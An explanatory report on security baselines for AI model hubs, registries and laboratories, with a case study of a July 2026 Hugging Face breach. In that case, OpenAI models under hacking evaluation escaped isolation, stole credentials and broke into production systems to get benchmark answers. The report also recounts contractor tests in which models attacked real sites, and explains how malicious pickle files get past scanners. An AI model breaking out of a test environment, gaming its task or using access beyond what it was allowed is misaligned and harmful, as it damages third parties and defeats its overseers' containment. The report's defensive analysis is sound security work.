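# Shared security baselines for AI model hubs, registries and laboratories

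## What a shared security baseline is and how to tell whether it works

A shared security baseline is a minimum set of security measures that every organisation in a group must have in place. The United States has baselines for its federal agencies' computer systems, and in Britain a firm must meet one to win certain government contracts. There are now proposals for something similar for the organisations that build and distribute artificial intelligence (AI) models. These organisations use one another's software and machines, so an intruder who gets into one can often reach others.

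In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied that the problem may feel new but that good practice for the companies involved has long existed (McKinney and Python, 2026). If that is right, the open question is whether turning this practice into a common minimum makes anyone safer or mostly produces paperwork.

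### The platforms a model passes through

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and gives it away. Its engineers write some training code, but most of the code they run comes from a package registry, a site that distributes ready-made software (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). These packages depend on others in turn. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects and counted 11,508 packages after following every dependency. The dependencies added nearly four lines of code for each line in the projects. The laboratory's engineers are trusting the maintainers of every package they use, along with the security of those maintainers' passwords and automated build systems. Early in 2026, attackers exploited this kind of trust in LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. They got in through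 a compromised dependency in its build system and published a release that stole cloud credentials and access keys.

Training then runs on the laboratory's own infrastructure or on rented cloud computers, usually inside a prebuilt bundle of software published by a company such as NVIDIA. The laboratory relies on the publisher of the bundle and, if it rents computers, on the cloud operator. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Two runs of the same procedure give slightly different weights, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no outsider can check the weights by repeating the training and comparing the results. A file's digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered the file since the laboratory took the fingerprint, but not how the file was made.

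Before release, the laboratory may hire an evaluation contractor, an outside firm that tests what an attacker could do with the model. Irregular, one such contractor, describes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* running thousands of simulated attacks per job, often within 48 to 72 hours. The laboratory trusts the contractor to keep those attacks inside the test environment, which in many cases the laboratory cannot inspect. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* calls this an uncomfortable level of dependency.

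Next the laboratory uploads the weights to a model hub, a site where people publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face, the largest, hosts more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and hubs of this size increasingly resemble package registries. The hub's operators assume that whoever logs in to the laboratory's account acts for the laboratory, and users assume that the hub delivers what the laboratory uploaded.

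In the last step, the model reaches a user's machine, and the user may well not have the original file. Other people modify, compress and republish open models. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that this can weaken a model's built-in safeguards while its performance stays the same, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). To run the model, the user installs serving software from a package registry, and so depends on package maintainers just as the laboratory did at the start. A single attack can cross several of these platforms. SC Media notes that in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test through a flaw in package-registry software and reached the hub's production systems.

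### Controls, baselines and certificates

A control is a single technical or organisational security measure, such as a limit on failed login attempts. A control catalogue is a long list of controls, and the best known is SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No organisation needs every control in a catalogue, so someone has to choose which ones to use.

A baseline is the result of that choice. In a companion to the catalogue, Ross and Pillitteri set out three security baselines for US federal agencies, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The low baseline contains 149 controls, including rules for managing accounts and remote access, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. One definition in NIST's *control baseline* entry describes the set as a starting point for tailoring, which is looser than a minimum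 because an agency may adapt it.

An overlay is a set of controls selected and adapted for one kind of system or one community. Since 2025 NIST has been developing overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems. Under NIST's *overlay* entry, an overlay may be stricter or less strict than the baseline it modifies, so two organisations can name the same baseline and run different controls. Overlays are attractive to a group of connected platforms because a community can also use one to agree on a common starting set of controls, a use that NIST's *Overlay Overview* recommends.

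Outsiders need a way to know whether an organisation has the controls. A certificate is an assessor's statement that the organisation met a named standard at a given time or over a given period. British firms can obtain one under Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic security. A self-attestation is the organisation's own statement, which no outsider has checked. The case of the software company SolarWinds shows the weakness of relying on such statements. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the company of overstating its security practices to investors before a major compromise of its software. In November 2025 the regulator and the company jointly asked the court to dismiss the case, The Hacker News reported. Investors had only the company's own statements about its security, and the case produced no verdict on whether those statements were accurate.

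### The weak-link argument

A well-run platform has reason to care about the controls at others because an intruder needs only one way in. In a hypothetical group of ten connected platforms, each has a 5% chance of a breach in any year. The chance that all ten get through the year without a breach is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one. If nine of the ten adopt a baseline that halves their risk to 2.5%, and the tenth stays at 5%, the chance of at least one breach falls to 24%.

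If the tenth platform is a careless one at 20%, the figure is 36%. Nine platforms have paid for better security, yet the group is barely better off than ten average platforms with no baseline. If the nine halved their risk again, to 1.25%, the figure would fall to 29%. Getting the tenth down to an ordinary 5% instead would lower it to 24%, probably for less money. This is the argument for a minimum standard that covers every platform, rather than ever higher standards for the members that were already keen.

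The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the baseline halves the risk, which is the claim that needs evidence. The second is that a breach at any member is a problem for the whole group, which is true only if the intruder can move on to other members or if they use what the intruder has altered. The third is that the ten risks are independent, so a breach at one platform does not change the chance of a breach at another.

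Identical controls undermine that independence, and this is the main objection to a shared baseline. Suppose that all ten platforms rely on the same control with the same hidden flaw, and that the yearly risk at each is still 5%. In the extreme case, they fail together or not at all. Compared with independent risks, the chance of at least one breach in a year falls from 40% to 5%, but the chance of losing all ten rises from about one in ten trillion to 5%. The expected number of breaches is half a breach a year in both cases, but after a common failure no unaffected platform remains to raise the alarm or supply clean copies.

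AI platforms already have many parts in common. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that when NVIDIA updates one of its prebuilt software bundles, the change reaches every training job and service built on it. Laboratories can also share contractors. In one test scenario, the contractor Irregular gave the target company a fictional name that happened to match a real domain. The test machines had internet access, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site. The same fault turned up at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because all four had used Irregular. Constantin (2026) therefore argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incident is more about supplier management than about four laboratories each losing control of a model.

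No baseline caused that failure, but a baseline that steered everyone towards one contractor or product would create more common points of failure. The choice of product can also matter a great deal. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 field studies of security controls in real organisations. They cite an insurer's finding that organisations with exposed devices from Fortinet, a vendor of virtual private networks for remote access, were three times as likely to file a claim. They found no comparable evidence about virtual private networks in general. The Fortinet figure is a correlation and may partly reflect who buys from that vendor. If it does reflect the product, a rule that named Fortinet would have exposed every member to the same risk. A rule that required secure remote access would have let members choose different products, but assessors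 would find it harder to decide whether a firm had met it.

### Adoption, conformance and outcomes

People who say that a baseline works may mean that organisations have adopted it, that they conform to it, or that it improves outcomes. Adoption is the easiest to show, and means that organisations have signed up, announced the policy or switched on the feature. Conformance means that the controls operate on all the systems they should cover, and continue to operate after the assessment ends. A baseline improves outcomes only if there are fewer incidents and losses than there would have been without it.

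Organisations can adopt a baseline and still conform to it poorly for a long time. In the Irregular incident, the people running OpenAI's test told the model that it had no internet access, but SC Media points out that the environment did have access. Anyone who read the instructions would have concluded that the test was isolated. Assessors who work from documents face this problem constantly. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) describes experiments with software that compares an organisation's written policies with standard controls. Distinguishing full from partial coverage was one of the most important sources of error, and overstating how much a partial policy covers can give false assurance. Even a correct reading would establish only what the policy covers, and staff may not follow it.

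A very common control, the second login factor, such as a code from a phone app on top of a password, illustrates the gap between conformance and outcomes. Woods and Seymour report a study of Microsoft accounts in which it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. They also report a study by Marsh, an insurance broker, which compared eleven controls across whole organisations by how much less often firms with each control filed insurance claims. The second login factor came last, with a reduction factor of 1.44, compared with 5.58 for hardening, which means closing or locking down whatever a system does not need.

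Both results can be true. A firm may require the second factor from administrators but leave old accounts without it, or let a login last for months before asking for it again. Marsh's clients may also be larger firms that face more capable attackers. Woods and Seymour conclude from evidence of this kind that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that rules mandating specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. Their material supports the first conclusion well, but the second is an inference, because the studies compared firms with and without controls and did not examine what happened after a mandate. Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data the review uses, although the measures that came out best, hardening and prompt patching, are not things an insurer sells.

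### Why comparisons of outcomes mislead

Comparing firms that hold a certificate with firms that don't can give a badly wrong estimate of the certificate's effect, even with perfect data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers breach 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms each year, and that the certificate has no effect on these rates. Careful firms are more likely to get certified, so 80% of certified firms are careful, compared with 30% of uncertified firms.

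| Per 100 firms | Careful firms | Breaches among them | Careless firms | Breaches among them | All breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80 | 1.6 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Uncertified | 30 | 0.6 | 70 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

Certified firms have less than half the breach rate of the others, so an insurer could reasonably use the certificate to set prices. But a regulator who made it compulsory because of these figures would not reduce breaches, because careless firms would get certified and remain careless. The difference in breach rates is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from which firms got certified. Comparing only careful firms would show this, since their breach rate is 2% with or without the certificate, but carefulness is hard to observe from outside.

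There are signs of the same thing in real data. In one study that Woods and Seymour discuss, 69% of ransomware victims with a second login factor paid the ransom, compared with 81% of victims without one. A second login factor does not help restore encrypted files, so the likelier explanation is that firms with one were better run in general and had other ways to recover.

Selection can also make security controls look less effective than they are. Financial firms invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because they hold a lot of money. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics can link more security spending, or the installation of updates, to more compromises. Once researchers account for each organisation's threat and exposure, indicators of good security help explain who gets compromised. A raw comparison may therefore make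 a baseline look better or worse than it is, and it is hard to tell which without information about the firms.

Better detection can raise the number of recorded intrusions even as the real number falls. For example, a firm that suffers ten intrusions a year might notice only three. After it adopts a baseline with better logging, intruders might succeed six times and the firm might notice five. Real intrusions would have fallen by 40%, but recorded ones would have risen by two thirds. The share that goes unnoticed can be large. According to SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in 2026 and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems, and of the affected organisations it managed to contact, two had not detected anything.

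Counts also depend on who discloses what, and when. Irregular told the laboratories about its faulty test in late July 2026, but the four companies disclosed it separately over seven weeks, with Google last, in September. On 7 August, Irregular would not say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A tally made that day would have missed Google. There is also disagreement about what counts as one incident. Irregular regards the disclosures as one underlying issue and not as materially separate incidents, but a critic quoted by The Record answered that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". A study of contractors may be right to count the faulty scenario once, but finding out how many outsiders were harmed requires counting the victims.

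Finally, attackers adapt. Woods and Seymour describe a test of Cyber Essentials on four hypothetical firms, for which researchers drew 200 known vulnerabilities at random. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 that could have affected the firms. But real attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities, choosing the ones that give the best return on their effort rather than a random sample. If a baseline closes those, attackers can look for something it omits.

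Attackers can also switch to targets outside the scheme. Suppose twenty attacks succeed each year, ten against members and ten against an equal number of outsiders. The scheme makes members harder to attack, and five of their attackers switch to outsiders. Members now suffer five breaches and outsiders fifteen, so members look three times safer, but the total is still twenty. Displacement is seldom that complete, since some attackers give up and others find the new target less profitable. Hardening and prompt patching have been standard advice for decades, as Woods and Seymour note, and they still rank highest in the field studies, which would be odd if attackers could always get around them without extra effort.

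## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its production systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. Hugging Face and the company that turned out to be responsible both later published long technical accounts, with enough detail to check whether existing controls already covered what went wrong.

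### From a dataset to the internal clusters

Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that people upload. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in this processing to run code on a worker, one of the programs that handle the datasets. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and clusters (groups of machines that run software together), and used them to move into several internal clusters over a weekend. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) traces both weaknesses to features that Hugging Face had built for convenience.

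Hugging Face later changed its account of the first weakness. Its July disclosure described a loader that ran code from a remote source. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of a later technical timeline, in which the first weakness let a dataset read files on the worker and only the second allowed code to run. Those files included secrets and access tokens, which let a program log in without a password. If the later account is right, the intruder could obtain credentials before running any code, and blocking foreign code would not have been enough.

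Hugging Face detected the intrusion from several security signals taken together, using software that sorts such signals with a language model. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, which it ran on its own machines.

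The analysed log held more than 17,000 recorded events, a count that measures the intruder's activity but is a poor measure of damage. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end of the intruder's access to 13 July. About 4,900 of the actions therefore took place on days before the intruder entered those systems.

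At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face had found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign that the intruder had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It had also checked its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean. It did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

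By then the company had closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests alerts had been slower to reach anyone over the weekend of the breach, though Hugging Face does not say so.

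### OpenAI's finding

Hugging Face did not know whose AI system had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The test used ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. Both companies concluded that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI acknowledged in August that isolation at the laboratory had failed (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

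The intrusion went further than the first disclosure suggested. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the models gained write access to some of Hugging Face's internal source code. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the models ran code on 41 workers. The models also downloaded four private code repositories and modified a private one, but nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face says that the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets connected with the test, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries.

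These later accounts do not contradict the original statement that public models and packages were intact. This is probably the most important finding for a model hub, because an altered model could have spread the attack to everyone who downloaded it. However, the finding rests on Hugging Face's own checks.

### Controls that already covered the failures

The weaknesses were specific to dataset processing, but they were familiar kinds of failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends remedies that predate AI agents, such as isolating whatever runs code, giving each program only the access it needs, and using credentials that expire quickly.

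The table matches the failures to SP 800-53, the NIST control catalogue, whose current revision dates from 2020. NIST wrote the catalogue for US federal agencies, and Hugging Face is a private company, so a gap does not mean that the company broke a rule. The last column is inference, because Hugging Face has described what went wrong but not what its internal policies required.

| Failure | Control in SP 800-53 | NIST baselines that include it | Where the gap lay (inference) |
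|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a stranger's dataset ran as commands | SI-10, input validation: check input before software interprets it | Moderate, high | Application, though the organisation chooses which inputs to check |
| The commands ran inside a production worker | SC-18(5), mobile code: run code from outside only in a confined virtual machine | None | Application, and also the baselines, which omit the control |
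| The worker could reach secrets and tokens that opened other systems | AC-6, least privilege: give each process only the access its task needs | Moderate, high | Application |
| The intruder moved from one cluster into others | SC-7, boundary protection: control traffic at the outer edge and at key internal boundaries | Low, moderate, high | Application, though the organisation decides which internal boundaries are key |

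Hugging Face's repairs fit this reading, since two of them applied old controls. According to The Hacker News, the company locked down access to its cloud metadata service, from which machines can obtain credentials, and isolated its clusters.

Still, some of the fault lies in the standard as well as in how it was applied. SI-10 covers only the inputs that an organisation lists, so a company that listed its web forms but forgot the settings files of datasets would conform on paper. SC-7 has a similar gap, because someone has to decide which internal boundaries count as key. A company could therefore have passed an assessment of both controls while being highly vulnerable to this attack.

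On confinement, the baselines themselves fall short. SC-18(5) describes almost exactly what a dataset processor needs, but even NIST's strictest baseline does not include it, so an organisation would have had to add it on its own. Chizhik argues that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls as on a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests software. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that dataset pipelines already get the same scrutiny as build systems, "which is almost none". If Krell is right, treating dataset pipelines the way companies actually treat their build systems would not have helped Hugging Face much.

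OpenAI says that its models used previously unknown flaws as well as stolen credentials, which supports the objection that no list of controls stops an attacker who finds a new flaw. The objection applies to input validation, which works only if someone has anticipated the dangerous input. It applies less to least privilege and internal boundaries, because those limit what an intruder can reach after getting in by any route. In one run described in OpenAI's technical report, a model took temporary credentials from a worker, and Hugging Face's systems let it inspect that machine but denied it the wider cluster's secrets. In other runs models did obtain such secrets, so the protection was uneven.

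The attack's speed is a harder problem. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". By OpenAI's account, the models went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Staff who read Saturday's alerts on Monday would have been far too late. SP 800-53 requires organisations to monitor their systems (SI-4, in all three baselines), but it sets no deadline for reacting to an alert.

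No control in the catalogue obviously addresses the problem with the commercial models. SP 800-53 includes a control for testing incident response (IR-3, in the moderate and high baselines), but such a test would have exposed the problem only if it had used real attack material. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

### What the two companies' certificates covered

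Both companies claimed to hold recognised security certificates at the time. A version of Hugging Face's *Security* page from November 2025 described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 certified, meaning an auditor had reported on whether its controls worked over a period of months. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* extends the claim to the Hub, the main site, and to Inference Endpoints, a service for running models. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* page still carried the claim on 22 July 2026, six days after the disclosure. The company also says it complies with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but compliance is a legal duty, not a certificate.

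Hugging Face does not appear to have been certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but the evidence is thin. When a user asked about it on the company's forum (Synergyglobal, in *Does Hugging Face have ISO/IEC 27001?*), the first answer was "Seems not".

OpenAI claimed more in its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, which named SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and related standards for cloud services and privacy. On its trust portal, OpenAI specified that the ISO 27001 certificate covered ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the API, the interface through which other firms' software uses its models. The SOC 2 report it described there as its most recent covered January to June 2025, ending a year before the breach. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated a week after the company admitted responsibility, sets out the scope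 product by product.

These certificates cover services that OpenAI sells. The attack started in OpenAI's research environment, which is not among the services it lists for the ISO certificate, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Nothing in this evidence suggests that the certificate misled businesses that used it to judge whether their own data was safe with OpenAI. But a certificate for ChatGPT Enterprise did not protect Hugging Face from an attack that started in the research environment. Assessments that customers ask for tend to cover risks to customers and can leave out risks to other platforms, which limits their value for a group of connected platforms.

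Hugging Face's own certificate is more relevant to the breach, which happened in the Hub's infrastructure. The company does not say on these pages which internal systems the auditor examined. If they included the dataset workers, the auditor missed or accepted their weaknesses. If they did not, a customer who read that the Hub was certified could easily have wrongly assumed that the certificate covered those workers.

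The breach shows that a model hub can hold a certificate while a stranger's dataset can still reach its production credentials. It doesn't show that certificates are useless. Many certified companies may never have been breached, and two breached companies are not enough to calculate a rate to compare with that of uncertified firms.

### Irregular and the risk from shared suppliers

Meta and Google were not involved in the Hugging Face breach, but both were among the four laboratories affected in 2026 by Irregular's faulty test scenario, in which some models attacked a real website instead of a fictional one. A security review of either company's own systems might well have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the test scenario they had bought.

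SA-9, the SP 800-53 control for outside services, is in all three baselines. It requires an organisation to hold its suppliers to the organisation's own security requirements and to monitor their compliance. Each laboratory could have used it to make Irregular prove that the targets were fictional and the network was closed. But SA-9 covers the relationship between one client and its supplier, so if a client discovers a fault, it does not require anyone to warn the supplier's other clients.

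OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test on its own infrastructure, and the benchmark's maintainers had no part in operating it, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. Better supervision of contractors would therefore not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

### Duties between platforms

Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered almost by accident that they were investigating the same attack. By OpenAI's account, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to start a separate investigation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. Its investigation had also found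 the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one.

Each company had part of the evidence, and neither had a routine way to combine it with the other's. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* noted that Hugging Face had not publicly shared its indicators of compromise, the technical traces by which others can recognise the same attacker. If Hugging Face had passed them to OpenAI on 17 July, OpenAI might have made the connection three days sooner, assuming Hugging Face had already found the server name by then, which is unclear. Companies also have good reason to keep such traces out of public view while an attacker may still be active, but they could share them through a confidential channel, such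 as the proposed SAFE exchange for AI security incidents.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's models had taken over two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. OpenAI disclosed one part of this activity in August, but Wiedermann-Moeller made his discovery only in September, and OpenAI then privately told Hugging Face about it. He thinks that catching the activity at the time could have prevented the July breach. This is hard to know, since researchers found no evidence that the May activity led to a break-in. But catching it would at least have given Hugging Face a reason to examine how its servers handled unusual files, two months before an intruder got in through a dataset.

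Platforms need to cooperate on exposed access tokens because the platform that finds a token often can't cancel it. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI's models used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the incident. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the services directly. That works only if the finder knows whom to contact and the service acts quickly on a message that may come from a stranger. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has mentioned an agreed deadline for either step.

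Much of the evidence was also on other people's machines. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs it recovered from an outside machine. A customer of the cloud company Modal was using that machine, and the models had turned it into a staging post. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face through files it had preserved from the outside account. If the owners had deleted those logs or files first, the investigation would have been slower and perhaps less complete. Ordinary repairs can also destroy evidence, because rebuilding a compromised machine erases the intruder's traces unless someone copies them beforehand.

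SP 800-53 partly covers such duties. SR-8, which is in all three baselines, calls for an organisation to agree with its suppliers on how they will notify one another of a compromise. AU-16 covers coordinating audit logs across organisations, but it is not in any of the baselines. Both work best between parties that already deal with each other, and the Modal customer may never have dealt with OpenAI. Every organisation involved could have fully met its own baseline without having any duty to the others. A baseline for connected platforms would have to specify whom a platform must warn and within how many hours, how fast the recipient must cancel exposed tokens, and how long everyone must keep the logs.

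## File formats, scanning and signing on model hubs

The intruder in the July breach got in through a dataset, but a downloaded model can also take over the machine that opens it. Model hubs and the software that loads models guard against this with file formats that cannot carry code, scanners that check for harmful files, and signatures that show who published a file. These controls differ in how much effort they require from users, which matters as much as how well they work.

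### How opening a file can run code

A model on disk is mostly numbers, and a program has to rebuild it in memory before using it. Python's built-in tool for saving and rebuilding objects is pickle. A pickle file is a small program whose instructions Python runs one by one to rebuild the object.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains which pickle instructions are dangerous. One kind imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments taken from the file. A harmless file might use them to turn stored values back into a table of weights. But a file can name almost any function, including the one that runs operating-system commands, and Python calls it while the model is still loading. The attacker doesn't need to find a flaw, because pickle is designed to work this way. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

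Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of them, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Independent auditors have reviewed it, and Kellas and colleagues describe it as secure. GGUF, a format often used for language models, also stores data rather than instructions.

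This protection covers only the weights. A model also needs code that defines how the weights combine to produce an answer, and a safetensors file doesn't include it. The code usually comes from a library the user has already installed, but sometimes from the model's own page on the hub. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that lets code from the hub run. A user who turns it on for a stranger's model loses most of the protection safetensors offers.

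Some formats try to store the model's structure as well, without using pickle, but this has proved hard to do safely. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined frameworks (libraries for building and loading models) that advertise secure loading of complete models. They found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model file run code of the attacker's choice, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular framework.

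### How common pickle still is

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories above the same download threshold contained pickle files. But they counted repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so the two figures don't show a fall from 45% to 9%. Publishers of new models may have largely moved on from pickle while people still download older models that use it. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that 59% of 22,834 model files were in unsafe formats,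 but these included some formats other than pickle.

Pickle looked even more common when measured by downloads. In March 2025, repositories with pickle files had over 2.1 billion monthly downloads. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and more than 400 million were from repositories with pickle alone. These counts are for whole repositories, so they don't show which file people opened when both formats were available.

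Many repositories have both formats because they kept their old files when safetensors versions were added. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) examined 418 changes that added safetensors files to existing repositories. Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool had produced 95.7% of them, and 98.7% of the repositories kept the old file. The tool made adoption quick and easy, but users could still load the dangerous format. The conversion service was also at risk because it had to open an uploaded pickle file to convert it. In February 2024, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could exploit this to hijack the service.

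### What scanners catch and what they miss

Hugging Face checks every uploaded file with ClamAV, a general malware scanner, and looks for passwords and keys that people have published by accident. For pickle files, it also lists the functions that the file would import. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, run further scans. Other hubs scan less or publish less about their scanning. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Kaggle does not publicly document any scanning of the models its users upload. PyTorch Hub stores no models and only helps users load them from GitHub.

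Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the function names against a list of known dangerous ones. A harmful file can get past this check by using a function that does the same damage but isn't on the list, or by storing the pickle data in a type of archive that the framework can open but the scanner can't.

Making the list longer helps only up to a point, because many functions are harmless or harmful depending on how a file uses them. For example, attackers can use `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, but ordinary image-recognition models use it too. A scanner that flags every file containing `getattr` will also flag those models.

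Two groups measured how often scanners make mistakes. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran several scanners on 84 harmful and 252 harmless files collected by Kellas and colleagues. They also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March and May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues used 92 harmful files, including most of the 84, and 959 harmless ones. PickleScan, in the first row of the table, is the scanner Hugging Face uses for pickle files.

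| Scanner | Harmful files missed, of 84 (Ali and Case) | Harmless files flagged, of 252 (Ali and Case) | Share caught of 41 malicious models on Hugging Face (Ali and Case) | Harmful files missed, of those it could read (Qin and colleagues) | Harmless files flagged, of those it could read (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 56% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 29% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
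| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 93% | not tested | not tested |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 80% | 1.2% | 99.5% |

Fickling's results depended heavily on the test set-up. In one test it missed nearly everything, which Ali and Case attribute to archives it couldn't open and instructions that made it crash. In the other it missed almost nothing, because it flagged nearly every file, including 99.5% of the harmless ones.

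Unreadable files also make the other miss rates look too low. PickleScan's 0% miss rate excludes at least seven harmful files that it couldn't read. ModelScan marked seven harmful files as safe and couldn't read another nine, so it failed to catch 16 of 92, or 17%. Whether an unreadable file is dangerous in practice depends on what the hub does with it. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found on Hugging Face, 685 had no valid scan result.

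PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit all caught a smaller share of the 41 malicious models from the live hub than of the harmful test files. One of these models gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. It stayed on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times before anyone detected it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older scanners, because Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, found all 41 models, so the count leaves out any malicious model that PickleScan caught but ModelShield missed.

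Unlike the scanners in the table, ModelShield loads and runs each model in a controlled environment and monitors what it does to the operating system. It flagged none of the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 harmful ones. Of the files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything malicious, often just printing a message. Much of the standard test set therefore consists of demonstrations rather than real attacks, which is another reason to be careful with the percentages.

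Qin and colleagues instead gave a language model a summary of what each file would do and asked it to judge the intent. Their tool caught every harmful file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, but with a different language model it missed 24 of the 92 harmful files. Both groups tested their own inventions, and nobody else seems to have repeated the results.

False alarms are arguably the bigger problem for a hub. The 41 malicious models were among 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. At that rate, 26,000 uploads would contain about ten malicious models. A scanner that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 1,300 false alarms, or 130 for each malicious model, and few people would keep reading its warnings.

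Among 8,859 recent files with valid results, Hugging Face's pickle scan labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

### Flagged models in other people's software

A warning on a hub helps only if the person loading the model sees it. In October 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reported the first large study of whether this happens. Researchers at Adelaide University searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. The names also appeared in the code of 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces.

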